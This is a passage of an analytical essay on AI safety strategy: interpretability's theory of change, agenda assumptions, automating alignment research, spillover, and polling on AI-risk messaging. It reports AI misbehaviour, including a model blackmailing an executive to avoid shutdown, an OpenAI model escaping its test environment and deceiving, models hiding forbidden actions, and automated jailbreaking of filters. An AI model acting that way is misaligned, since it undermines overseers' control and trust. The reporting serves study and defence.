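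The last link can fail without anybody making a mistake. For several years, developers learned a lot about a model's intentions by reading the reasoning it wrote out before answering, but this method is becoming less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals.

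### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers have publicly revised their theory of change over several years and explained their reasons. Most of them work on mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines by its aim of completely specifying a neural network's computation, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

Chris Olah, a founder of the field, gave an early account of why interpretability would help, which Evan Hubinger recorded in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah named four benefits and put auditing first. If developers can inspect a finished model before they release it, they get a second chance to fix problems that arose in training. Nanda (2022) collected 19 arguments for interpretability in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* and asked a small discussion group to rate each one. The group rated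 speeding up other alignment research highest, followed by finding deception in a trained model and then auditing a trained model in full. It rated helping rival developers trust one another's systems lowest. These were quick opinions, and Nanda warned readers not to take them seriously.

The group disagreed about when to use the tools. Nanda preferred to inspect models after training, because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside. Even a very capable deceiver would not know how to disguise them, much as a person would not know how to hide thoughts from mind-reading aliens. Training a model against the tools would give it that feedback, and the tools would probably stop working. Others thought that a model could learn to deceive by habit, without any deceptive thoughts for the tools to detect. They preferred to use the tools during training, when a model's deception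 would still be clumsy and training could steer the model away from it.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) began as a critique of Nanda's list and expanded to cover much else. Nanda was mostly unpersuaded at the time. But in a July 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, said that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

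Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A single neuron, one of a network's basic computing units, often seems to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers generally thought this happens because networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so unrelated concepts share them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is meant to separate these concepts by rewriting the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that each stand for one concept. The team measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. It now regards this as a mistake, because nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered. The team learned much more from trying to use the features. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built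 on them would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, which turned out to be mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help to uncover things that nobody was looking for, including a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

The team therefore now starts from a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on today's models that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. Google DeepMind also no longer favours trying to prove that a model is aligned, since interpretability is good at producing insights about particular behaviour but poor at giving a complete account of a model. It would rather explain single incidents. If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or merely confused, because scheming calls for a much stronger response. Gathering enough evidence about one act is far easier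 than showing that a model would never scheme.

In 2026 part of the case against the ambitious programme weakened. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons can describe its computation about as concisely as a sparse autoencoder can. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own founding examples, some of which he had helped to discover. In a preliminary audit of one open model, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, roughly 90 percent had one main job and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had interpreted about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata says the exact figures depend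 on what counts as one job, but differences in definition do not explain such a wide gap.

Researchers at Anthropic came to a similar view by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output, not only at what makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. In practical tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

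So neurons are readable and somewhat useful, but that removes only one of the obstacles Google DeepMind listed. Models now work through long chains of reasoning, with an element of chance at every word, and call outside tools. Knowing what each neuron does is a bit like knowing what every word in a contract means without having worked out what the contract commits the parties to. It is also somewhat unclear how far the findings extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that frontier developers keep their models' designs secret, so outsiders cannot check whether Goodfire's techniques apply to them, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

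On 3 December 2026, ten days after Shone and Dunlap's posts, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's own team had moved away from full reverse-engineering over the past year, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models had begun to misbehave in ways that needed investigating, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another was that models' written reasoning had become a weaker source of evidence.

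*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool from the team. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in English and another to reconstruct the state from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test but did not say so. The training does not require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that the tool can produce false reports of the thoughts an auditor is looking for, and that nobody can trace which part of the internal state led to a description.

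That post also criticises the practical turn in general. Interpretability takes more work than observing a model's behaviour, so if both have to compete on the same tasks, the research that survives will be whatever did best on them, rather than whatever improved anyone's understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that anyone can name a theory of change for the most important discoveries in advance. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. This is a fair warning against judging every project by its results within a few years, but it is less help to someone deciding what to fund, because most research without a theory of change does not turn out to be as important as Newton's. Google DeepMind's compromise is to let researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks,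 and then look for a task that would test what they think they have learned. Two weeks seems short for a new science, given that Cammarata's work on neurons took many months.

The discussion group's top-ranked theory from Nanda's list, that interpretability helps other safety work, has held up best. The clearest example is its use in repairing tests that models had learned to recognise. Interpretability can also provide evidence about real incidents. Using it during training remains promising but fragile, because enough training pressure breaks every such method that Google DeepMind knows of. Olah's original hope, that a developer could inspect a model and confidently declare it safe, has the least support.

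### What different agendas assume

Arb Research, a research consultancy, reviewed the whole of technical AI safety in 2025 and wrote a theory of change for nearly every agenda. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda and were not specialists in most of them, but comparing the theories shows how much their assumptions about the world differ. The review also records what kind of case each agenda is meant to handle, from average to worst. In the table below, the assumptions for iterative alignment and debate come from the review, and the others follow from how each agenda is supposed to work.

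| Agenda | How it should lower the risk | What has to be true | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Developers correct each model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs | Models improve smoothly and find it hard to deceive anyone at the first attempt | Average |
| Filtering training data | The model never learns dangerous facts or habits | The model cannot work them out from what remains | Average |
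| Reverse-engineering | Researchers work out a model's algorithm and predict its behaviour in new situations | People or AI systems can understand frontier models in enough detail | Worst |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides | True claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones | Worst |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | The system proves that its outputs meet a formal safety standard | Somebody can express safety, and the relevant part of the world, in mathematics | Worst |
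| Agent foundations | A mathematical theory of agents leads to designs that stay safe as they modify themselves | The theory arrives in time and developers build on it | Worst |

Iterative alignment rests on some of the most optimistic assumptions and employs the most people, more than 500 by the review's estimate. This may be reasonable, because companies need models to behave well to sell them, so they pay for this work whatever they believe about catastrophe. But their funding also suggests that an extra researcher worried about takeover will usually add more elsewhere, for example in the theory of agents, which companies have no commercial reason to fund.

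The agendas can also fail for the same reason. If models become skilled at deception, iterative alignment will fail, and so will any other agenda that relies on tests to reveal models' faults. A funder who wants to spread the risk should therefore look for agendas that depend on different assumptions, not just different methods. Data filtering and iterative alignment use very different methods, but neither would do much about a model that learned harmless facts and drew dangerous conclusions from them.

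Anthropic bases its recommendations on a forecast. It thinks the main reason current AI systems pose no catastrophic risk is that they lack the necessary abilities. Once systems have those abilities, developers will need another reason for confidence, such as evidence that the systems are aligned. The measurements Anthropic had when it wrote this covered fairly superficial properties. It therefore asks for ways to find out why a model behaves well, since a model could do the right thing for a reason that stops applying in a new situation. This work would be less useful to someone who expects AI to remain a tool that people check at every step.

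### Having AI systems do the research

All of these agendas are short of time and people, which is why many researchers hope to hand much of the work to AI systems. The plan has four premises:

1. AI systems become able to do useful alignment research before any of them is able to take over.
2. Developers assign enough of their models and computing power to it.
3. The systems do the work honestly, or people can tell when they don't.
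4. The results arrive in time to shape the training of more powerful systems.

Developers decide whether the second premise holds, and commercial competition makes it doubtful. A model that can speed up safety research can probably also speed up research that makes models more capable, and a company racing its competitors will want to use it for that.

The main objection to the third is that if the systems are already trustworthy, the hardest part of the problem is solved, and if they are not, somebody has to check their work. Anthropic explains why checking gets harder as models improve. Developers train a model on a signal, such as the approval of human judges, that stands in for what they want, such as correct answers. If the judges make predictable mistakes, a capable model can learn them and give answers that look right to the judges even when it has better ones. In alignment research,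 the model could produce a safety method that convinces human readers but does not work.

Anthropic describes several possible solutions, none yet proven for systems more capable than people. One is to have AI assistants trained on *R* help the judges, which gives a better signal *R′*, and then to repeat the process with assistants trained on *R′*. Nanda's 2022 list includes a similar idea, in which aligned systems of about human ability interpret more powerful ones. In any such sequence, an error can pass from one generation to the next. If each step has a 95 percent chance of preserving a sound check, the chance that five steps in a row all preserve it is 77 percent. Another approach is to train a strong model on a weak supervisor's judgements and hope that it learns the task instead of the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers have tried this by having GPT-2 supervise GPT-4, a much newer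 model whose work people could still mark. A third approach is to use a model's internal activity to find out whether it believes its own answer.

The first premise has become much more plausible in 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. They found that agents with their tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) had AI agents describe what individual neurons do, a job far too large for people, and then tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would fire.

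Anthropic has also automated the search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it aimed to match everything the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty could find, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. The automated system competed against bounties that ran from April to September on the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic judged its own success, but it is easy to check whether a prompt gets past a filter.

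The same is true of the other two examples. The researchers knew what was wrong with the misaligned model because they had put it there, and a neuron either fires when its description predicts or doesn't. AI systems may therefore speed up the checkable parts of safety research long before anyone can rely on them for the rest, such as deciding whether a theory of alignment will hold for a system nobody has built. People can prepare by turning more of the problem into tasks with known answers. Anthropic suggests experiments in which researchers hold the true signal *R*\* but give the model only a flawed one, to see whether an oversight method closes the gap between the two. The British AI Security Institute starts from the same premise but looks for dishonesty directly, by testing AI research assistants for sabotage.

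### Capability spillover

Safety research can also make AI more capable, or bring dangerous systems closer. The classic example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop it to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. It also turned language models into products the public wanted to use.

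The philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development can help in judging such cases. It recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, because the order in which they arrive matters. Suppose a project has a one-in-five chance of bringing a necessary alignment method forward by six months, an average gain of 1.2 months. If it also has an even chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by two months, the average loss is one month, which leaves a net gain of only 0.2 months. If a frontier developer would have found the same trick within a few weeks anyway, publishing it brings dangerous AI forward by a few weeks at most.

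Some people seek spillover on purpose. The review by Arb Research describes an agenda, associated with the company AE Studio, of seeking "negative alignment taxes". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, so when the tax is negative, the safer method also performs better. This strengthens the adoption link, because companies need no persuading to use a method that improves their product. But for the same reason, companies are most likely to discover such methods themselves. The case for this agenda is strongest where the improvement is real but nobody has a commercial reason to look for it.

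The *TAIS RFP*, a 2025 call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy (a large funder now called Coefficient Giving), applies a related test to the problems themselves. It prefers to fund work on models that skilfully pursue goals their developers tried to forbid. It gives lower priority to models that misunderstand a request or make something up. The funder expects these failures to become rarer anyway as developers make models more capable, so a safety researcher who fixes them is mostly doing the product team's job.

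Progress on some safety benchmarks may only mean that a model is bigger. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave dozens of models a general capability score based on ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including a widely used test of truthfulness. Such a test is still useful, since people have good reason to want truthful models, but its scores are a poor indicator for a theory of change. A better indicator would be improvement beyond what a model's general capability predicts.

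Spillover is hardest to judge for interpretability. A tool that explains why a model cheats can also explain why it fails at a paid task, and developers will use it for both. Dickens's charge that earlier safety research made AI easier to sell applies to interpretability as much as to human feedback. Keeping the work secret would not help much, because other safety researchers would also lose access to it, while the companies' own teams would still have it.

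### The cost of training researchers

If most of the value of research lies in the people it produces, it may be cheaper to train people directly. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, modelled the cost-effectiveness of several programmes for students and professionals. It measured the benefit in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of research weighted by the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. Its estimates varied more than a hundredfold between programmes. The models are now mostly out of date, because the field has grown and AI does more of the research, but the unit is still useful.

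In an invented example, a course costs $600,000 and brings three students into safety research who would not have entered it otherwise. Each works for ten years on topics that count for half as much as the standard, so the course produces 15 quality-adjusted years at $40,000 each. If two of the three would have entered the field anyway, the cost rises to $120,000 per quality-adjusted year. The result therefore seems to depend almost entirely on what the students would have done without the course, which nobody can observe.

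The cost per quality-adjusted year depends less on how many of the three researchers are real additions once salaries are included. Paying them $100,000 a year each adds $3 million, which brings the cost to $240,000 per quality-adjusted year. If only one of them is a real addition, it is $320,000. A funder who will later pay these salaries should include them, though whoever runs the course can leave them out.

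The number of people already in the field also affects the answer, and it is hard to establish. Hazem's figure is about 1,100. Arb Research assigns 500 or more people to iterative alignment, which would be nearly half of that total, but many of them work on commercial models and might not call themselves safety researchers. Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Other interpretability*, a page on the review's website for work that fits no standard category, estimates the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. One good course could noticeably enlarge a group of that size but would make little difference to iterative alignment.

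Growth on this scale also changes which people are scarce. Twenty new interpretability researchers need supervision, and experienced supervisors take years to train, which is a serious drawback for anyone who expects advanced AI soon. AI agents that can run experiments may reduce the need for junior researchers and increase the need for people who can choose good research questions. Some graduates will take their skills to teams that make models more capable, and the estimate should count this as a harm.

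A total of research years also omits much of what Dafoe wanted to count. A graduate who leaves research after a year to advise a minister adds almost nothing to that total, although advising a government as it decides what to do about AI may be worth more than a decade of papers.

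## Communicating the risks

A warning about AI makes systems safer only if someone believes it, prioritizes it over other concerns, and then either decides differently or pushes somebody else to. A researcher can at least give a developer a finished method, but a person who writes a book or runs a campaign depends on other people for almost every step.

### From message to decision

In the full chain, a message changes what people believe and then how much they care, which puts pressure on decision-makers or gets their attention, and finally changes a decision. It is easy to mistake belief for caring. Someone who tells a pollster that AI could cause a catastrophe believes it, but AI is a priority for them only if it affects how they vote, what they campaign for or what they work on.

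*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier political science to explain why this matters. When voters rank an issue low, elites and institutions mostly determine what happens. Communicators can therefore try to make voters care so much that politicians have to respond, or appeal directly to the few people who will decide anyway.

If an article reaches a million voters, persuades one in twenty of them, and changes the vote of one in fifty of those it persuades, it changes 1,000 votes, scattered across the country. A briefing for one senior official might achieve more, or nothing if the official changes jobs the next month.

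| Audience | How a warning could change a decision | Where the chain tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Voters believe it, rank it high and reward politicians who act | People agree but vote on something else |
| Officials | An official takes it seriously and uses existing powers or drafts a rule | The official moves on, or concludes that the country must build the technology first |
| AI developers | Staff or executives accept that their own model may be dangerous and change its training or release | They accept the danger but expect a competitor to go ahead anyway |

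Unlike the other two audiences, many developers already believe the general argument that AI might be dangerous, so another essay making it will probably have little effect on them. A test result about the model they plan to release next month might influence them more.

### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence urging the whole world to make it a priority to reduce the danger that AI causes human extinction, as with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign.

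Most Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI when pollsters asked. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of people in its own survey agreed and 26 percent disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 voters in which 70 percent agreed, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40 percent did. These surveys cannot show that the statement changed anyone's mind, because nobody had asked the same question before it came out. In the Rethink Priorities survey, the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more. About 23 percent of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

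There is little sign that the public came to care more. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the statement, the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park and an open letter calling for a pause. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a crude measure, since a person can worry about AI without typing either phrase, but a lasting public movement would probably have shown up in the search data.

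The statement may have had more effect on officials. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in the months before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. But ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the letter calling for a pause had come out that March, so it is impossible to tell how much of this attention the statement caused. The chief executives' signatures presumably helped, because officials can't easily dismiss a company's warning about its own product. Yet the same companies went on training larger models after their leaders had publicly warned of the risk.

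### Whether talk of extinction distracts or advertises

Critics objected that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The journal *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and the rest British. Except for a control group that saw no headlines, each participant read five news headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, or its benefits.

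The headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI's capacity to cause present harms 0.18 points higher. In the second, the headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple testing, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants also thought present harms were much more likely than catastrophe.

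So the objection seems to be wrong about what people worry about. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result to argue that people should presume such claims are false. That goes a bit far, because the experiments did not measure things scarcer than worry, such as a legislature's time or space in a newspaper. For example, if a committee holds one AI hearing a year and devotes it to extinction, that hearing won't cover biased hiring software.

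Warnings might also advertise AI's power. An investor who hears a chief executive say that the company's product could end civilisation may mainly conclude that the product is powerful. Hoes and Gilardi's participants came away thinking that AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. But warnings don't seem to make the public like AI any better. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other large harms. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

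Investors and defence ministries may react differently, because they can hope to own powerful AI. But investors can already see sales figures, so they probably learn little from another warning. The concern is more serious with a government that hears for the first time that AI could decide a war. A warning meant for that government should explain why building such AI first would not make the country safe.

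In Hou and colleagues' study, the articles worsened the general mood, but the evidence on whether they made people fear losing control of AI was inconclusive. This is another difficulty for campaigners, because arguments about takeover depend on that belief. There was also evidence that readers' views on whether developers or users are responsible for harm hardly changed. The articles reduced trust in safety testing, which is a problem for campaigners who propose compulsory tests. In the main part of the study, 718 other people read neutral articles, and whether these described AI in human terms made little difference.

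### From research to public warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its history on the theory of how to align advanced AI. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so they would try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. They thought such an agreement was also improbable, but more likely to work than the research.

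In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. Some of the best evidence on how people respond to its argument comes from a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same survey before and after the event.

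Before the talk, these 89 people on average put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, at 50.5 percent. Afterwards the average was 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
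|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The change among the experts comes from only two people, so it may mean nothing. The newcomers' change is more interesting, because Trippenbach and colleagues predict that a message as stark as the book's title will backfire with most people. They cite psychological research in which people reminded of their own death become defensive and cling to their existing views. None of the 15 newcomers at Harvard reacted like that. But they had chosen to attend an evening event about why everyone might die, and people who find the idea repellent or silly presumably didn't come. The audience's starting estimate was about ten times the 5 percent median that AI researchers gave in response to a similar question in 2023.

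The study had no control group, Soares was both the speaker and one of its two authors, and some people may have felt they ought to report more concern after hearing him. The share who agreed that AI risk should be a global priority also rose, from 93 to 96 percent, but agreeing with that statement is easy. The study observed a change in belief on one evening, and nobody measured whether the audience then did anything. MIRI's aim requires the governments of several major powers to do a great deal at the same time.

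### "AI 2027" and the named date

"AI 2027", which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, presents the same danger as a story about the near future, with dates, in which AI takes over more and more of the work of improving AI. It has two endings, one in which companies and countries keep racing and lose control, and another in which they slow down. Readers who disagree with the story can point to the month where they think it goes wrong, which is harder to do with a general warning. Some readers disliked having only two endings because this seemed designed to push them towards the slower one.

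According to Axios' *First look*, Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, and it caused a stir among AI researchers and in the media. That is remarkable elite attention for an unofficial document about a speculative danger, but it shows only that the scenario reached these readers. Vance could have concluded that America should slow down or that it should hurry, and no decision has been publicly traced to his reading it. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such scenarios to do worse with the public. People consistently underestimate exponential growth, so a story that depends on it feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss once the headlines have passed.

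A year in the title also invites ridicule if the year passes without the predicted event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI will cross some dramatic threshold by the end of a given year. The forecast may be sound, but seven times out of ten the forecaster will look foolish, and fewer people will listen to the next warning. A vaguer warning would avoid this, but only by giving nobody a reason to act now. It is better to publish the whole range of dates, along with smaller predictions that can be checked earlier. If AI has taken over a certain share of programming by the month the forecaster named, the audience has some reason to keep listening even when the main event is late. However, most people remember the title, which has no room for a probability distribution.

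### Demonstrations as evidence

Both the book and the scenario ask readers to fear something that has never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast this with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that changed opinion. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. No one has such memories of an AI takeover, so researchers have tried to give sceptics something to look at.

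In June 2025, for example, Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers worked as email assistants in an invented company. When a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, it often threatened to expose the affair. A sceptic who had claimed that models would never do this without being told to now had to argue something narrower, such as that the set-up was contrived. The researchers had deliberately contrived it, leaving the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. Such a demonstration can show that a behaviour is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often the behaviour will happen in ordinary use.

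Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script told them to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. After this script, both conservatives and liberals found the future risks plausible.

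We can't attribute the whole difference to the incident, because the second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupider with a stronger one that it is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect. It also tested an optimistic script, which people found unconvincing, but the team was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules and may have written the optimistic script less well. Even so, the comparison suggests that the testimony of powerful people, on which the 2023 statement relied, persuades only those who already trust them.

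Demonstrations of risk have come closest to having their intended effect with developers. For example, OpenAI delayed a model in September 2026 after tests on that model. A company about to release a model can't dismiss such results as someone else's model behaving badly in someone else's experiment, as an outside sceptic can.

### Which messages move people

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last overall. Existential risk was last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

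The method only ranks the 18 messages against one another, so one would have come first even if none would have led anyone to sign a petition. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely connected the fear with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A voter who becomes politically active over jobs may demand a tax on automation, which would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday worries will push AI in general up the political agenda and create demand for broader safeguards. That's plausible, but they measured only which messages people found compelling.

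Whether people need to fear catastrophe depends on what the campaign wants them to support. In Engagious's first round, participants supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The rules in its recommended message include government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. People may need to be more worried before they support more drastic measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a nationally representative American survey from 2023, finds that people who see more risk in AI are more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems. This is a correlation, and some people may have reported more risk because they already disliked AI, but it is consistent with the idea that few people will accept drastic measures against a danger they consider small.

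Experiments on other remote dangers suggest that a risk can come to feel close without much change in people's policy views. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two studies in which participants used an AI system to simulate how a distant policy problem might affect their own lives. The simulation made the risk feel close in both studies, but its effect on support for policy varied. Compared with reading a short description, it shifted attitudes to science funding by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers) and attitudes to protecting satellites from hackers by 0.54. One possible reason is that science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, so people had already made up their minds. If so, warnings about AI will change fewer minds as the subject becomes more familiar, which is also consistent with the Harvard table.

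Most of this evidence also comes from people who had just received the message. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a small pilot in which, after about three minutes of material, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of regulation. People who have just read a campaigner's leaflet can guess which answer the campaigner would like. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares used better measures, but also surveyed people on the same occasion. If the Harvard audience's rise of about six percentage points halved every month, less than a tenth of a point would be left after six months. The rise may last much longer, since people who change their minds sometimes go on to read and talk about the subject, but a campaign that needs votes next November should survey the same people again before assuming that it will last.

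### Agreement and priority in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans agreed with the general message that AI needs restraint. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll from the same week, in which 91 percent called AI guardrails important and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In July, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) found that 89 percent favoured requiring companies to publish their safety test results.

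Hardly anyone will tell a pollster they oppose guardrails, so such figures probably overstate how firm the support is. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, tried to correct for this by making 1,007 likely voters choose between options, most of which were presented with the strongest objection to them. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters still preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative, including no regulation and a ban.

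When pollsters ask which issues matter most, however, AI ranks well below the economy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities. In an October AP-NORC survey cited by EconoTimes, 85 percent named the economy among the issues most important to their vote and 35 percent named AI. Even the 35 percent overstates AI's priority, because people could name several issues. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which lets people give any answer, only about 1 percent named computers or technology.

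| What Americans said in 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI guardrails are important | 91% | Quinnipiac, in EconoTimes |
| AI is developing too quickly | 64% | AP-NORC, in Labow |
| AI is among the most important issues for my vote | 35% | AP-NORC, in EconoTimes |
| Computers or technology are the country's top problem | 1% | Gallup |

Congress seems to have noticed the lower figures. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6 percent chose AI or data centres, while 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. A member of Congress who gets this advice will not expect to lose their seat over AI. Wide agreement doesn't put safety rules on the agenda, but it makes voting for them fairly safe once somebody has put them there.

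Where people do feel strongly about AI, they may be demanding something other than safety. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and Gallup found that 30 percent of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. A campaign could quickly turn this opposition into pressure. But if a town rejects a data centre because of electricity bills, the company may build it in the next county and train the same model there.

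The gap between the AI regulation people want and what they think they have is also wide outside the United States. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites polling in which 89 percent of Britons wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers and 15 percent thought there was already enough regulation. The post asks whether occasional bursts of political pressure can last long enough to produce broad safeguards.

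Campaigners also worry that warnings will turn AI safety into one party's cause, which the other will then oppose. Democrats are already more alarmed than Republicans. In Labow's figures, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious. The parties are closer on what to do. Similar shares of both told AP-NORC that human control should be a high priority, and the AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences in its poll negligible.

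None of these polls shows that warnings caused the gap, which could equally reflect people's views of the president or of technology companies. The gap still suggests taking some care over who delivers the message and what policies they propose. Engagious found conservatives more receptive to particular rules than to "more regulation", and some conservative men feared that China would remain unconstrained if America restrained itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is more ambitious than most of the domestic rules.

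### Blunt and moderate warnings

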